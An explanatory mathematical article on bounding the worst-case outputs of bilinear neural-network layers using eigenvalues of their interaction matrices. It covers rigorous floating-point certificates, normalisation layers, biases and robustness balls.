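# Worst-case output bounds for bilinear layers from their interaction tensors

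## What is a bilinear layer, and what is a worst-case output bound?

A bilinear layer is a component of some neural networks. It takes a list of numbers x, applies two different linear maps to it, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and passes the products through a third linear map:

f(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)).

Here W, V and P are matrices of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. If x has n entries and the layer has h hidden units and m outputs, then W and V are h × n matrices and P is an m × h matrix.

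A worst-case output bound is a number that the layer's output cannot exceed for any input of a given size. Each output of a bilinear layer is a quadratic polynomial in the input, and its coefficients can be computed from W, V and P by matrix multiplication. Finding how large an output can get therefore means maximizing a known polynomial over inputs of that size. This is easy for a single output, but finding the maximum length of the whole output vector is computationally hard in general.

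### A gated linear unit without the nonlinearity

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The original feed-forward layer computes P max(0, Wx), where max(0, ·), or ReLU, replaces negative entries with zero. A gated linear unit (GLU) adds a matrix V and computes P(σ(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)), where σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Dauphin and colleagues introduced it in 2016 with the sigmoid as σ. The sigmoid maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, so each entry of σ(Wx) acts as a gate that scales the matching entry of Vx. They also suggested leaving out σ, which gives the bilinear layer, and credited that version to Mnih and Hinton (2007).

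Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared these layers in transformers with equal parameter counts and equal computation. The models learned to fill in missing stretches of text. The table gives their log-perplexity on text held out from training, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better. (GELU and Swish are smooth relatives of ReLU.)

| Feed-forward layer | What P multiplies | Held-out log-perplexity |
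| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | max(0, Wx) | 1.677 |
| GLU | sigmoid(Wx) ⊙ Vx | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | Wx ⊙ Vx | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | max(0, Wx) ⊙ Vx | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | Swish(Wx) ⊙ Vx | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | GELU(Wx) ⊙ Vx | 1.633 |

The scores of a single design typically varied by 0.003 to 0.010 across shorter repeat runs, so the gap between the bilinear layer and ReGLU means little, but the lead over ReLU is probably real. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, got a similar result when training language models of 500 million parameters. A variant with bilinear layers and similarly modified attention needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss.

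Deployed models nevertheless use the nonlinear gates, as Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*. An existing model can be made bilinear through further training, so their conclusion that a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch is a little too strong. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, converted a model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually flattening its Swish function into a straight line, which raised the loss by about 0.05.

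The layer is tractable because it has no σ. It multiplies Vx by Wx, which is a linear function of the input, so one formula covers all inputs. A ReLU layer also computes a product, of Wx and a mask of zeros and ones. But Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, observes that this description is circular, because one can find the mask only by running the layer on the input in question.

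### From the weights to a quadratic form

Pick an output direction u, that is, a vector of length 1 in the output space. It might pick out one output, or the difference between two outputs, or some feature that a later part of the network reads. The output along u is the inner product uᵀf(x). Write wₐ and vₐ for the a-th rows of W and V, taken as column vectors, and cₐ for the a-th entry of Pᵀu, which is the weight of hidden unit a in the direction u. Then

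uᵀf(x) = Σₐ cₐ (wₐᵀx)(vₐᵀx) = xᵀ(Σₐ cₐ wₐvₐᵀ)x = xᵀMx, where M = Wᵀ diag(Pᵀu) V

and diag(Pᵀu) is the diagonal matrix with the numbers cₐ on its diagonal. The entry of M in row i and column j is the coefficient of the product xᵢxⱼ. The output along u is therefore a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, with no higher-order terms.

M is usually not symmetric, and part of it has no effect. Split it into a symmetric part S = ½(M + Mᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(M − Mᵀ), for which Aᵀ = −A. Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose:

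xᵀAx = (xᵀAx)ᵀ = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx.

A number that equals its own negative is zero, so A drops out for every x. (In terms of coefficients: x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product, so only the sum of their two coefficients matters, and symmetrising splits that sum evenly.) What remains is the interaction matrix

Q_u = ½(Wᵀ diag(Pᵀu) V + Vᵀ diag(Pᵀu) W), with uᵀf(x) = xᵀQ_u x.

Papers use the term "interaction matrix" differently. Pearce and colleagues first call the product wₐvₐᵀ for a single hidden unit the "interaction matrix" and then assume the symmetric form. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) uses the term only for wₐvₐᵀ and calls the weighted sum the "interaction operator".

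Symmetrising is more than tidiness once bounds are at stake. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs,

f(x) = (x₁x₂, x₁²),

which comes from setting both rows of W to (1, 0), the rows of V to (0, 1) and (1, 0), and P to the identity. For the first output, M has a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Its largest singular value is 1. (The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest length of Mx over all x of length 1, or how far the matrix can stretch a vector.) That would suggest that x₁x₂ might reach 1 on inputs of length 1. It cannot: the largest value is ½, at x₁ = x₂ = 1/√2. The symmetric matrix Q_u has ½ in both off-diagonal corners, and its eigenvalues are ½ and −½. An eigenvalue of Q is a number λ for which Qv = λv for some nonzero vector v. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, with eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and its singular values are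 the absolute values of its eigenvalues. In this example the eigenvalue gives the true maximum, and the same holds in general along any one direction.

The symmetric matrix is also the only one that the function itself determines. The identity

4xᵀQy = (x + y)ᵀQ(x + y) − (x − y)ᵀQ(x − y)

recovers every entry of a symmetric Q from values of the quadratic form. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use the general version of this fact to decide when two networks compute the same function from their weights alone. For bounds it has a convenient consequence. One can swap W and V, or double a row of W and halve the matching row of V, and neither the function nor its interaction matrices change. A bound computed from the interaction matrices therefore cannot depend on how training happened to divide the work between W and V, while a bound computed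 from W and V separately might.

Stacking the interaction matrices of all m output coordinates gives the interaction tensor B, which has one index for the output and two for the pair of inputs. The matrix for any output direction u is the sum of these matrices weighted by the entries of u. Sharkey wrote down the tensor for (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), whose entries are each the product of one weight from W and one from V. Pearce and colleagues multiplied in P and symmetrised each output's matrix.

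B grows quickly with the length of the model's vectors. Tarasov and colleagues calculate the sizes for LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with vectors of 4,096 entries, as if its feed-forward layers were bilinear. One interaction matrix would have about 17 million entries. The tensor for one layer would have about 69 billion, more than eight times the parameter count of the entire model. Nobody has to write it out, because W, V and P determine it completely and together contain only about 176 million numbers.

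### The two questions

The Euclidean norm ‖x‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Fix a limit r on the length of the input. Two maxima are then of interest:

- the largest |uᵀf(x)| over all x with ‖x‖ ≤ r, for one chosen direction u;
- the largest ‖f(x)‖ over all x with ‖x‖ ≤ r.

It is enough to solve both for r = 1. Multiplying x by t multiplies Wx and Vx by t and their product by t², so f(tx) = t²f(x). Every nonzero input of length at most r is a unit vector times some t no greater than r, so the maximum over inputs of length at most r is r² times the maximum over unit vectors. This relies on the layer having no biases, which are constants that many layers add to Wx and Vx. Biases add linear and constant terms to f, so the r² rule fails.

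The worst-case output norm is the answer to the second question at r = 1. Answering the first question for each coordinate and combining the results can overestimate it. In the example, the first output is at most ½ and the second at most 1, so by Pythagoras the output's length is at most √(¼ + 1) ≈ 1.12. But the two outputs peak at different inputs, so the length never reaches this bound. Since f(x) = x₁·(x₂, x₁), the length is |x₁|‖x‖, which is at most 1 for unit vectors.

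The number 1.12 is an upper bound on the worst-case output norm, meaning that no allowed input produces a larger output norm. It is somewhat too high, since the exact bound is 1, which the output norm reaches at the input (1, 0). Lower bounds are easier to find, because the output norm at any allowed input is a lower bound on the worst case. At x = (0.6, 0.8), for instance, the output norm is 0.6, so the worst case is at least 0.6. A search that finds larger outputs only raises the lower bound, and it cannot by itself show that nothing larger exists.

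For that one needs a proof, ideally in the form of a certificate, meaning data from which anyone can quickly check that an upper bound holds. The example has a short one:

‖x‖⁴ − ‖f(x)‖² = (x₁x₂)² + (x₂²)².

Expanding both sides confirms the identity. The right-hand side is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so ‖f(x)‖ ≤ ‖x‖² for every input. Finding such an identity may take a lot of work, but checking it doesn't require repeating the search.

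Cruder upper bounds can be computed without a search. One is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix or tensor's squared entries. This norm is never smaller than the quantity sought here. For the example's tensor, it is √1.5 ≈ 1.22.

### Why averages and test sets do not answer them

A worst case can be far from an average. Suppose one output of a layer is x₁², and the input has n entries and length 1. The average of x₁² over all input directions is 1/n, because the n squared entries sum to 1 and each has the same average. The maximum is 1, so at a width of 4,096 it is 4,096 times the average.

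Averages are also much easier to compute. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show that for inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution (independent bell-curve entries), one can calculate the expected inner product of two networks' outputs from the weights, without sampling. Applied to one bilinear layer and itself, this gives the mean squared length of the output as

Σₖ (2‖Qₖ‖² + (tr Qₖ)²),

where Qₖ is the interaction matrix of output k, ‖Qₖ‖ here means its Frobenius norm, and the trace tr Qₖ is the sum of its diagonal entries. For the two-output example the result is 4. No comparably simple formula is available for the worst-case output norm.

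The largest output on a test set is a lower bound on the worst case, and how close it is depends on which inputs the set includes. In the example, if the test set contained only unit vectors with |x₁| below 0.1, no output would be longer than 0.1, a tenth of the true maximum.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues built a realistic example of this blind spot, though they were measuring changes in a network rather than the size of its outputs. They trained a bilinear classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training after stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the images and labelling those images "9". The network learned to classify stamped images as "9" 96% of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. Its outputs on clean images were almost the same before and after the continued training. Comparing outputs on stamped images revealed the change, but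 only someone who already knew about the diamond would have thought to do that.

A worst-case bound covers every input of the permitted length, including stamped images and inputs that no photograph or sentence would ever produce. The layer may therefore never come near its worst case in use, and a bound that is exact over all these inputs can still be pessimistic for the ones that occur.

### Where the idea comes from

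In a 2023 note, Sharkey proposed bilinear layers as an aid to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network computes its outputs by examining its internals. He hoped that an exact algebraic expression for the layers would eventually support stronger claims about safety, and let researchers infer a model's behaviour without necessarily running it.

The following year, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) turned the algebra into a method in *Weight-based Decomposition*. They chose an output direction, formed its interaction matrix, and studied the matrix's eigenvectors. The longer paper on bilinear MLPs, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, applied the method to image classifiers and language models. In many cases, a few eigenvectors accounted for much of an output.

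In a single sentence of that paper's discussion, Pearce and colleagues write that "we could plausibly prove bounds on a layer's outputs" by quantifying the residual weights, which are the weights that an explanation of the layer leaves out. Suppose someone explains the output along u by a few large terms of Q_u and discards the rest, a matrix R. The explanation's error on input x is then xᵀRx, so an upper bound on |xᵀRx| over all inputs of length at most r limits the error on every such input.

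The paper proposes such bounds but does not compute one. Pearce and colleagues evaluated their truncated matrices by measuring how well the approximations correlated with the true values on sampled text, which does not determine the worst case.

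## How large can the output be along one chosen direction?

Bounding the output along a single direction u takes one eigenvalue calculation. Let λ_min and λ_max be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the interaction matrix Q_u. Over all inputs of length r, the output uᵀf(x) = xᵀQ_u x takes exactly the values from r²λ_min to r²λ_max.

The proof rests on the spectral theorem, by which the eigenvectors of a symmetric n × n matrix can serve as coordinate axes for the input space. Call them v₁, …, vₙ, each of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₙ. Write cᵢ = vᵢᵀx for the coordinates of x along them. Then

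‖x‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ² and xᵀQ_u x = Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ².

If ‖x‖ = r, the numbers cᵢ²/r² are non-negative and sum to 1, so the output is r² times a weighted average of the eigenvalues. An average cannot lie above the largest of the numbers that go into it or below the smallest. The input x = rv₁ puts all the weight on λ_max, and x = rvₙ puts it all on λ_min, so the output reaches both ends. To get the values in between, turn the input gradually from one to the other:

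x(θ) = r(cos θ · v₁ + sin θ · vₙ), with output r²(λ_max cos²θ + λ_min sin²θ).

The length stays at r, and the output moves continuously from the top of the interval to the bottom as θ goes from 0° to 90°.

If the input can have any length up to r, the output can take any value from r² min(0, λ_min) to r² max(0, λ_max), because scaling an input by t multiplies its output by t². This interval differs from the one for inputs of length exactly r only when all the eigenvalues have the same sign. For example, f(x) = ‖x‖² always equals r² on inputs of length exactly r, but it can take any value from 0 to r² on inputs of length at most r.

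The largest absolute output is therefore r² times the larger of |λ_min| and |λ_max|, which is also the largest singular value, or spectral norm, of Q_u. The bound is exact because an allowed input, r times an eigenvector, attains it. (Biases or a differently shaped input set can spoil this, as the next section explains.)

The theorem also applies to simplified versions of a layer. Pearce and colleagues kept only ten eigenvectors per digit in a handwritten-digit classifier, and the classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy. For every input of length at most r, dropping small eigenvalues this way changes the output by at most r² times the largest dropped magnitude.

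### An example with three different bounds

One example is the output y = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ on inputs of length 1. Two hidden units can produce it if one computes x₁·x₁, the other computes x₁·x₂, and P gives them weights 1 and 2, respectively.

The quickest bound treats each hidden unit separately. On unit vectors, |wₐᵀx| is at most ‖wₐ‖, and likewise for vₐ, so |y| ≤ Σₐ |cₐ|‖wₐ‖‖vₐ‖, where cₐ is the weight of hidden unit a. In the example, this gives 1 + 2 = 3. This bound is too large partly because it treats x₁ and x₂ as if both could equal 1, when their product is at most ½ on a unit vector. In general, the largest value of (wᵀx)(vᵀx) over unit vectors is ½(‖w‖‖v‖ + wᵀv), and using this formula for each unit lowers the bound from 3 to 2. The bound is still too large because it adds maxima that occur at different inputs, (1, 0) for x₁² and (1, 1)/√2 for 2x₁x₂.

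One can also skip the symmetrising step and take the spectral norm of M, which has rows (1, 2) and (0, 0). The result, √5 ≈ 2.24, is the maximum of zᵀMx over independently chosen unit vectors z and x, reached at z = (1, 0) and x = (1, 2)/√5. But a bilinear layer has the same x on both sides of M, and using (1, 2)/√5 on both sides gives an output of only 1. Symmetrising never makes the bound worse, because the spectral norm of ½(M + Mᵀ) is at most the average of the norms of M and Mᵀ, which are equal.

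The interaction matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). Its eigenvalues solve λ² − λ − 1 = 0, so they are (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.62 and (1 − √5)/2 ≈ −0.62. The output reaches its maximum of 1.62 at about (0.851, 0.526) and its minimum of −0.62 at about (0.526, −0.851). The unit-by-unit bound of 3 is nearly twice the true maximum, even with only two hidden units.

### A certificate from both sides

Suppose someone claims that λ is the exact maximum of xᵀQ_u x over unit vectors. Two pieces of evidence settle the claim. One is a unit vector v with vᵀQ_u v = λ, which shows that the output gets that high, and an eigenvector for λ_max will do. The other is a proof that the matrix λI − Q_u is positive semidefinite, where I is the identity matrix. A symmetric matrix A is positive semidefinite if xᵀAx ≥ 0 for every x, and positive definite if xᵀAx > 0 for every nonzero x. Since

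xᵀ(λI − Q_u)x = λ‖x‖² − xᵀQ_u x,

positive semidefiniteness means precisely that the output never exceeds λ‖x‖². To bound the absolute value, one also checks λI + Q_u.

In the example, write φ for (1 + √5)/2. Because φ − 1 = 1/φ,

φ‖x‖² − (x₁² + 2x₁x₂) = (x₁/√φ − √φ·x₂)².

The right-hand side is a square, so y cannot exceed φ‖x‖². The square is zero when x₁ = φx₂, which is the direction of the top eigenvector.

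For larger matrices, the standard way to find such an identity is Cholesky factorisation, which writes A as RᵀR with R upper triangular. If such an R exists, then xᵀAx = ‖Rx‖², a sum of squares. The algorithm computes R entry by entry, taking one square root per row. In exact arithmetic, it succeeds on every positive definite matrix and fails on any matrix with a negative eigenvalue, where it reaches the square root of a negative number or a division by zero.

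### Making the check safe against rounding

Computers usually do these calculations in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits, so a computed eigenvalue is an estimate and may be too low. The power method can also give a low estimate. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until the vector lines up with a dominant eigenvector. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with certified robustness, points out that this method approaches the spectral norm from below. Stopping early therefore gives a value below the norm, which could be mistaken for an upper bound.

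*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines an unsound program for certifying that no small change to an image will alter a classifier's answer. The researchers trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. This hardly changed the network's actual sensitivity, but the program's estimate of it fell sharply. The program reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust, yet the researchers found successful attacks, within the certified distance, on 8,682 of the images it had certified. A programming error caused this failure, but they found that rounding alone could also produce a sensitivity estimate of zero when the weights were small enough.

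The positive semidefiniteness check is the weak point of the eigenvalue bound. The matrix λ_max I − Q_u has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, and an arbitrarily small error can make it negative. Rump (2006), in *Verification of Positive Definiteness*, calls the problem ill-posed for this reason and tests for positive definiteness instead. Here that means certifying a number λ′ slightly above λ_max. Martin-Dorel and Roux (2023) also note in *ValidSDP* that Cholesky can run to completion in floating point on a matrix that is not positive semidefinite.

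Rump's remedy is to make the test a little harder to pass. He proved that if floating-point Cholesky finishes on a matrix, its smallest eigenvalue lies above −c, for a small number c that one can compute in advance. The procedure for a bilinear layer is then:

1. Compute an approximate top eigenvalue with any eigensolver, and pick a slightly larger λ′.
2. Form A = λ′I − Q_u and subtract c from each diagonal entry, rounding down.
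3. Run Cholesky on the result. If it finishes, A is positive definite and λ′ is a proven upper bound. If it breaks down, raise λ′ and try again.

Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and Roux (2019), in *Primitive Floats in Coq*, give a sufficient shift in closed form:

c = (n + 1)ε / (1 − 2(n + 1)ε) · tr A + 4n(2(n + 1) + maxᵢ Aᵢᵢ)η.

In double precision (64-bit), ε = 2⁻⁵³ and η = 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁵, so the second term is negligible. At n = 4,096, if the trace of Q_u is close to zero, the shift c is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ times λ′, so the rigorous bound is too high by a few parts in a billion. In 32-bit arithmetic, ε = 2⁻²⁴ and the shift is about as large as λ′, which makes the test useless. It makes sense to run the check in double precision even if the network uses lower precision.

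The computed Q_u may also differ from the true one, since each entry is a sum over all the hidden units. Rump's test can account for this. Let E be the matrix of known bounds on the error in each entry. Subtracting an upper bound on the spectral norm of E from the diagonal, in addition to c, makes a successful run valid for every symmetric matrix within those error bounds, including the true Q_u.

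The lower bound needs less care. An approximate eigenvector v̂ is still a valid input, so v̂ᵀQ_u v̂/‖v̂‖² is a true lower bound on λ_max after allowing for rounding in that evaluation. Rump used a related bisection to bound the smallest eigenvalues of a set of test matrices, and for most of them the upper and lower bounds agreed to more than seven digits. The difficult cases had a smallest eigenvalue that was tiny compared with the rest of the matrix. This is less of a concern here, because the largest absolute output depends on the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude.

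Rump's argument takes a few pages of error analysis, where a mistake would be easy to miss. Martin-Dorel and Roux report a version checked in the proof assistant Coq, in which a six-page paper proof became about 5,100 lines of code.

There are other ways to make the check rigorous. *Weil positivity in compact windows* (2026), a paper in pure mathematics, bounds the difference between the matrix A and the product of its computed Cholesky factors. No eigenvalue of A can be further below zero than this bound. *A computer-assisted proof of one-cell snaking and lattice trapping* (2026) uses floating-point Cholesky only to suggest an invertible integer matrix B. It then uses exact integer arithmetic to test whether each diagonal entry of BABᵀ exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A bad choice of B can make this test fail, but if the test passes, A is positive definite.

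All these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed layer rounds. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) exploited this gap in a digit classifier by adding a million to every neuron of its last hidden layer and then subtracting the effect. This changed almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The modified network kept 98.33% accuracy, but for 24 of the 9,549 test images that an exact-arithmetic certifier approved, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same search found no such failures in normally trained networks. A bilinear layer is vulnerable to a similar trick. Two hidden units with enormous outputs and opposite weights cancel out of Q_u, but adding and subtracting them in floating point can erase the digits of the smaller terms. A guarantee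 about the deployed layer needs an extra allowance for rounding error, which is probably tiny unless someone has tampered with the weights.

### Lists of directions

One often cares about several directions. Each has its own interaction matrix and eigenvalue problem, and each resulting bound is exact. The direction vectors don't need to have length 1, because Q_u scales in proportion to u.

A natural choice of direction is the difference between two logits, the scores that a classifier or language model turns into probabilities, because only differences between logits affect those probabilities. Ten classes give 45 pairs, and one matrix covers both orders of each pair. Its λ_max limits how far the layer can push class i above class j, and its −λ_min limits the reverse. In a language model the classes are tokens, or word fragments, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens has about 8.4 million pairs.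 Solving one eigenvalue problem per token takes much less computation and still gives a valid bound for every pair, λ_max(Q_i) − λ_min(Q_j), though usually not an exact one.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. If the encoder has no bias, the raw activation of each dictionary feature is the inner product of the layer's output with a fixed vector, so an eigenvalue bounds it exactly.

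The computation for each direction has three main steps. Forming Q_u takes about 2hn² operations. Finding its eigenvalues takes about 4n³/3, nearly all of them to reduce the matrix to tridiagonal form, where only the diagonal and the entries next to it can be nonzero. Finding the eigenvalues of the tridiagonal matrix is fast. *Revisiting Eigenvalue-Only Divide-and-Conquer Tridiagonal Eigensolver from Algorithmic Perspective* (2026) reports 60.5 milliseconds on one GPU for a matrix of size 65,536. Bounding the output from above and below takes two Cholesky factorisations. Each takes about n³/3 operations, as *A survey on Bayesian inference for Gaussian mixture model* (2021) derives.

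*Porting the Nonlinear Optimization Library HiOp to Accelerator-Based Hardware Architectures* (2026) reports that solving a dense symmetric system of size 16,000, a task dominated by a similar factorisation, took 0.81 seconds with a GPU library and 13.61 seconds with Intel's library. At n³/3 operations, the GPU speed is about 1.7 trillion operations per second. The table uses a more cautious one trillion. Its first two rows use the widths and dictionary sizes of language models that Pearce and colleagues trained, and the last is for a hypothetical LLaMA-3-8B with bilinear layers and a dictionary 16 times its width.

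| Layer | Inputs n | Hidden units h | Directions | Operations per direction | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small story-writing model | 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1.3 billion | 3 seconds |
| Model with 335 million parameters | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 11 billion | 3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3-8B, if bilinear | 4,096 | 14,336 | 65,536 | 620 billion | 11 hours |

These estimates are rough, and small matrices tend to run less efficiently than large ones. But the largest job should still finish overnight on one GPU, and it is easy to split across several because the directions are independent.

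Exact bounds for separate directions confine the outputs to a box, but the layer may never reach the box's corners. The separate bounds usually do not combine into an exact joint bound because the outputs peak at different inputs, as in the earlier two-output example. We can expect the same of trained layers. Pearce and colleagues note that eigenvectors for different directions overlap, so an input chosen to excite one digit's eigenvector may also excite those of several other digits.

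## Is the bound still exact for other sets of inputs?

The eigenvalue bound is exact for inputs in a ball or on a sphere centred at zero, but the inputs to layers in practice often lie in other sets. For a single output direction, an exact bound is still easy to compute when the inputs fill an ellipsoid, or a ball around any point. For a box, such as all images whose pixels lie in given ranges, finding the exact bound is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

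### After a normalisation layer

In most transformers, a normalisation step comes just before the feed-forward layer and controls the size of its input. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its n entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. As *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes, the division moves every vector onto the sphere of radius √n, and the gains generally stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid. The layer's input is therefore x = Ds, where D is the diagonal matrix of gains and s has length √n, and the output along u is

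xᵀQ_u x = sᵀ(DQ_uD)s.

This is again a quadratic form on a sphere, so the output ranges exactly from n times the smallest eigenvalue of DQ_uD to n times the largest. (Implementations add a tiny constant before dividing, so s is slightly shorter than √n. The bound on the absolute output still holds, and inputs can come as close to it as one likes.)

In the earlier example y = x₁² + 2x₁x₂, with gains of 1 and 2, the matrix DQ_uD has rows (1, 2) and (2, 0). Its largest eigenvalue is 2.56, so y is at most 5.12. The smallest centred ball that contains the ellipsoid has radius 2√2 and would give a bound of 12.9.

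LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing. This puts s on a sphere of radius √n inside the mean-zero subspace, the set of vectors whose entries sum to zero. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) shows that, after multiplication by the gains, the possible inputs lie where a hyperplane cuts an ellipsoid. Let U be a matrix whose n − 1 columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the mean-zero subspace. The exact limits on y are then n times the smallest and largest eigenvalues of UᵀDQ_uDU. In the example with both gains equal to 1, LayerNorm can only produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so y is always −1. Over the whole sphere, y would range from −1.24 to 3.24.

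These bounds are exact for the full ellipsoid, but the activations that occur may fill only part of it. The story-writing model that Pearce and colleagues trained has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and reads at most 256 at a time. That allows about 10⁹²⁵ different full-length texts, which is too many to check but finite, so most points of the ellipsoid never occur.

### With biases

A layer with biases b and c computes P((Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c)), so each output has linear and constant terms as well as quadratic ones. Pearce and colleagues absorb the biases into the weights by appending a constant 1 to the input and attaching b and c to W and V as extra columns. This gives a layer without biases that has n + 1 inputs and an interaction matrix with one extra row and column. If x has length at most r, the longer vector has squared length at most r² + 1, so multiplying r² + 1 by the largest eigenvalue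 magnitude of the enlarged matrix gives a valid bound, but usually not an exact one.

For example, one hidden unit can compute y = 2x as (2x + 0)(0x + 1). The augmented matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and its largest eigenvalue is 1. For |x| ≤ 3 the bound is 9 + 1 = 10, but y is never more than 6. The top eigenvector, scaled to length √10, is (√5, √5). An output of 10 would require the appended entry to be about 2.24, but it is always 1. The bound is loose because it covers every vector in a disc of radius √10, while the actual inputs lie on a line segment inside that disc.

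The bound can be made exact by appending a suitable number t in place of the 1 and dividing the bias columns by t, which leaves the function unchanged. The off-diagonal entries become 1/t, and the bound becomes (9 + t²)/t. At t = 3 this equals 6, the true maximum. By the duality argument in the next subsection, this works in general if one sets aside the constant term, finds the t that gives the lowest upper bound, and adds the constant back. Sometimes the lowest bound is only a limit, as t goes to zero or infinity.

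Many models avoid the problem because they have no biases. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models and found that this did not harm performance. The exception was a toy classifier that decides whether an image is similar enough to a target image. It benefited greatly from biases because it had to learn a threshold.

### In a ball around a given input

Robustness questions concern small changes to a particular input x₀. Write x = x₀ + d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε, drop the subscript from Q_u, and let g = Qx₀. Then

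xᵀQx = x₀ᵀQx₀ + 2gᵀd + dᵀQd.

Maximising this over d is called the trust-region problem. Applying the centred-ball bound to the ball of radius ‖x₀‖ + ε, which contains all the allowed inputs, gives a valid bound, but it can be far above the true maximum.

To get a better bound, choose a number μ ≥ 0 that is large enough to make μI − Q positive definite. For every allowed d, the quantity ε² − ‖d‖² is non-negative, so adding μ times this quantity cannot lower the expression:

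2gᵀd + dᵀQd ≤ με² + 2gᵀd − dᵀ(μI − Q)d.

Completing the square shows that the right-hand side is largest at d = (μI − Q)⁻¹g, where it equals με² + gᵀ(μI − Q)⁻¹g. Each such μ gives a valid upper bound, and the lowest of them turns out to be the true maximum:

max xᵀQx = x₀ᵀQx₀ + min over μ ≥ max(0, λ_max) of [με² + gᵀ(μI − Q)⁻¹g].

If gᵢ is the component of g along the i-th eigenvector of Q, the last term is Σᵢ gᵢ²/(μ − λᵢ). The bracket is therefore a convex function of one variable, which is quick to minimize once the eigenvalues and eigenvectors are known.

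The matrix μI − Q has no inverse at the boundary μ = λ_max. If g has a component along a top eigenvector, the sum goes to infinity as μ approaches λ_max, so the minimum is at some μ > λ_max. If g has no such component, the terms for the top eigenvectors become 0/0 and count as zero, and the minimum can be at μ = λ_max.

The derivation so far proves only that the right-hand side is an upper bound. The S-lemma shows that it is exact. Let p and q be quadratic functions, with q positive somewhere. The S-lemma states that p(d) ≥ 0 at every point where q(d) ≥ 0 if and only if some μ ≥ 0 makes p(d) − μq(d) ≥ 0 for every d. Here q(d) is ε² − ‖d‖², and p(d) is a proposed bound T minus the output at x₀ + d. If T is an upper bound on the ball, the lemma guarantees a μ that proves it. The maximum output on the ball is the smallest such T, so some μ proves that bound too.

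This holds even though the output need not be a convex or concave function of d, because of a property called hidden convexity. If each d is plotted as a point, with ‖d‖² on the horizontal axis and p(d) on the vertical axis, these points and everything above or to the right of them form a convex region. If T is a valid bound, no point lies in the corner where ‖d‖² < ε² and p(d) < 0, so a straight line separates the region from that corner, and the slope of the line gives μ. *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete proof of hidden convexity for two quadratic functions.

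For a worked example, let y = 2x₁² − x₂² on the ball of radius 1 around x₀ = (0, 1). Then Q = diag(2, −1), g = (0, −1), and y is −1 at the centre. The function to minimize is μ + 1/(μ + 1) over μ ≥ 2. It increases with μ, so its minimum is at the boundary, where it equals 7/3. The maximum of y is therefore −1 + 7/3 = 4/3, and y reaches it at about (0.94, 0.67) and (−0.94, 0.67). The smallest centred ball that contains these inputs has radius 2 and gives 2² × 2 = 8, six times the true maximum. The choice μ = 2 also supplies a certificate:

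4/3 − y = 2(1 − ‖d‖²) + 3(d₂ + 1/3)².

Inside the ball, neither term on the right can be negative.

Applying the method to −Q gives the smallest output. If the inputs lie exactly at distance ε from the centre, μ may also be negative, as long as it is at least λ_max. This version covers LayerNorm with a learned shift, which moves the ellipsoid away from zero. Extra constraints can make the bound inexact. *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) gives a sufficient condition for the bound to stay exact when one linear constraint is added. In the terms used here, the condition is that the top eigenvalue of Q occurs at least twice and some point satisfies both constraints strictly.

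### The safe radius of a one-layer classifier

Suppose a classifier consists of one bilinear layer without biases, so that the logit for class k is xᵀQ_k x, and it predicts the class with the largest logit. The safe radius of an input x₀ is the distance from x₀ to the nearest point where another class's logit equals the predicted class's. If there are K classes and the classifier predicts c at x₀, the prediction stays c as long as the K − 1 differences xᵀ(Q_c − Q_k)x are all positive. Each difference is zero on a quadric, a surface defined by a quadratic equation, so the safe radius is the smallest distance from x₀ to any of these surfaces.

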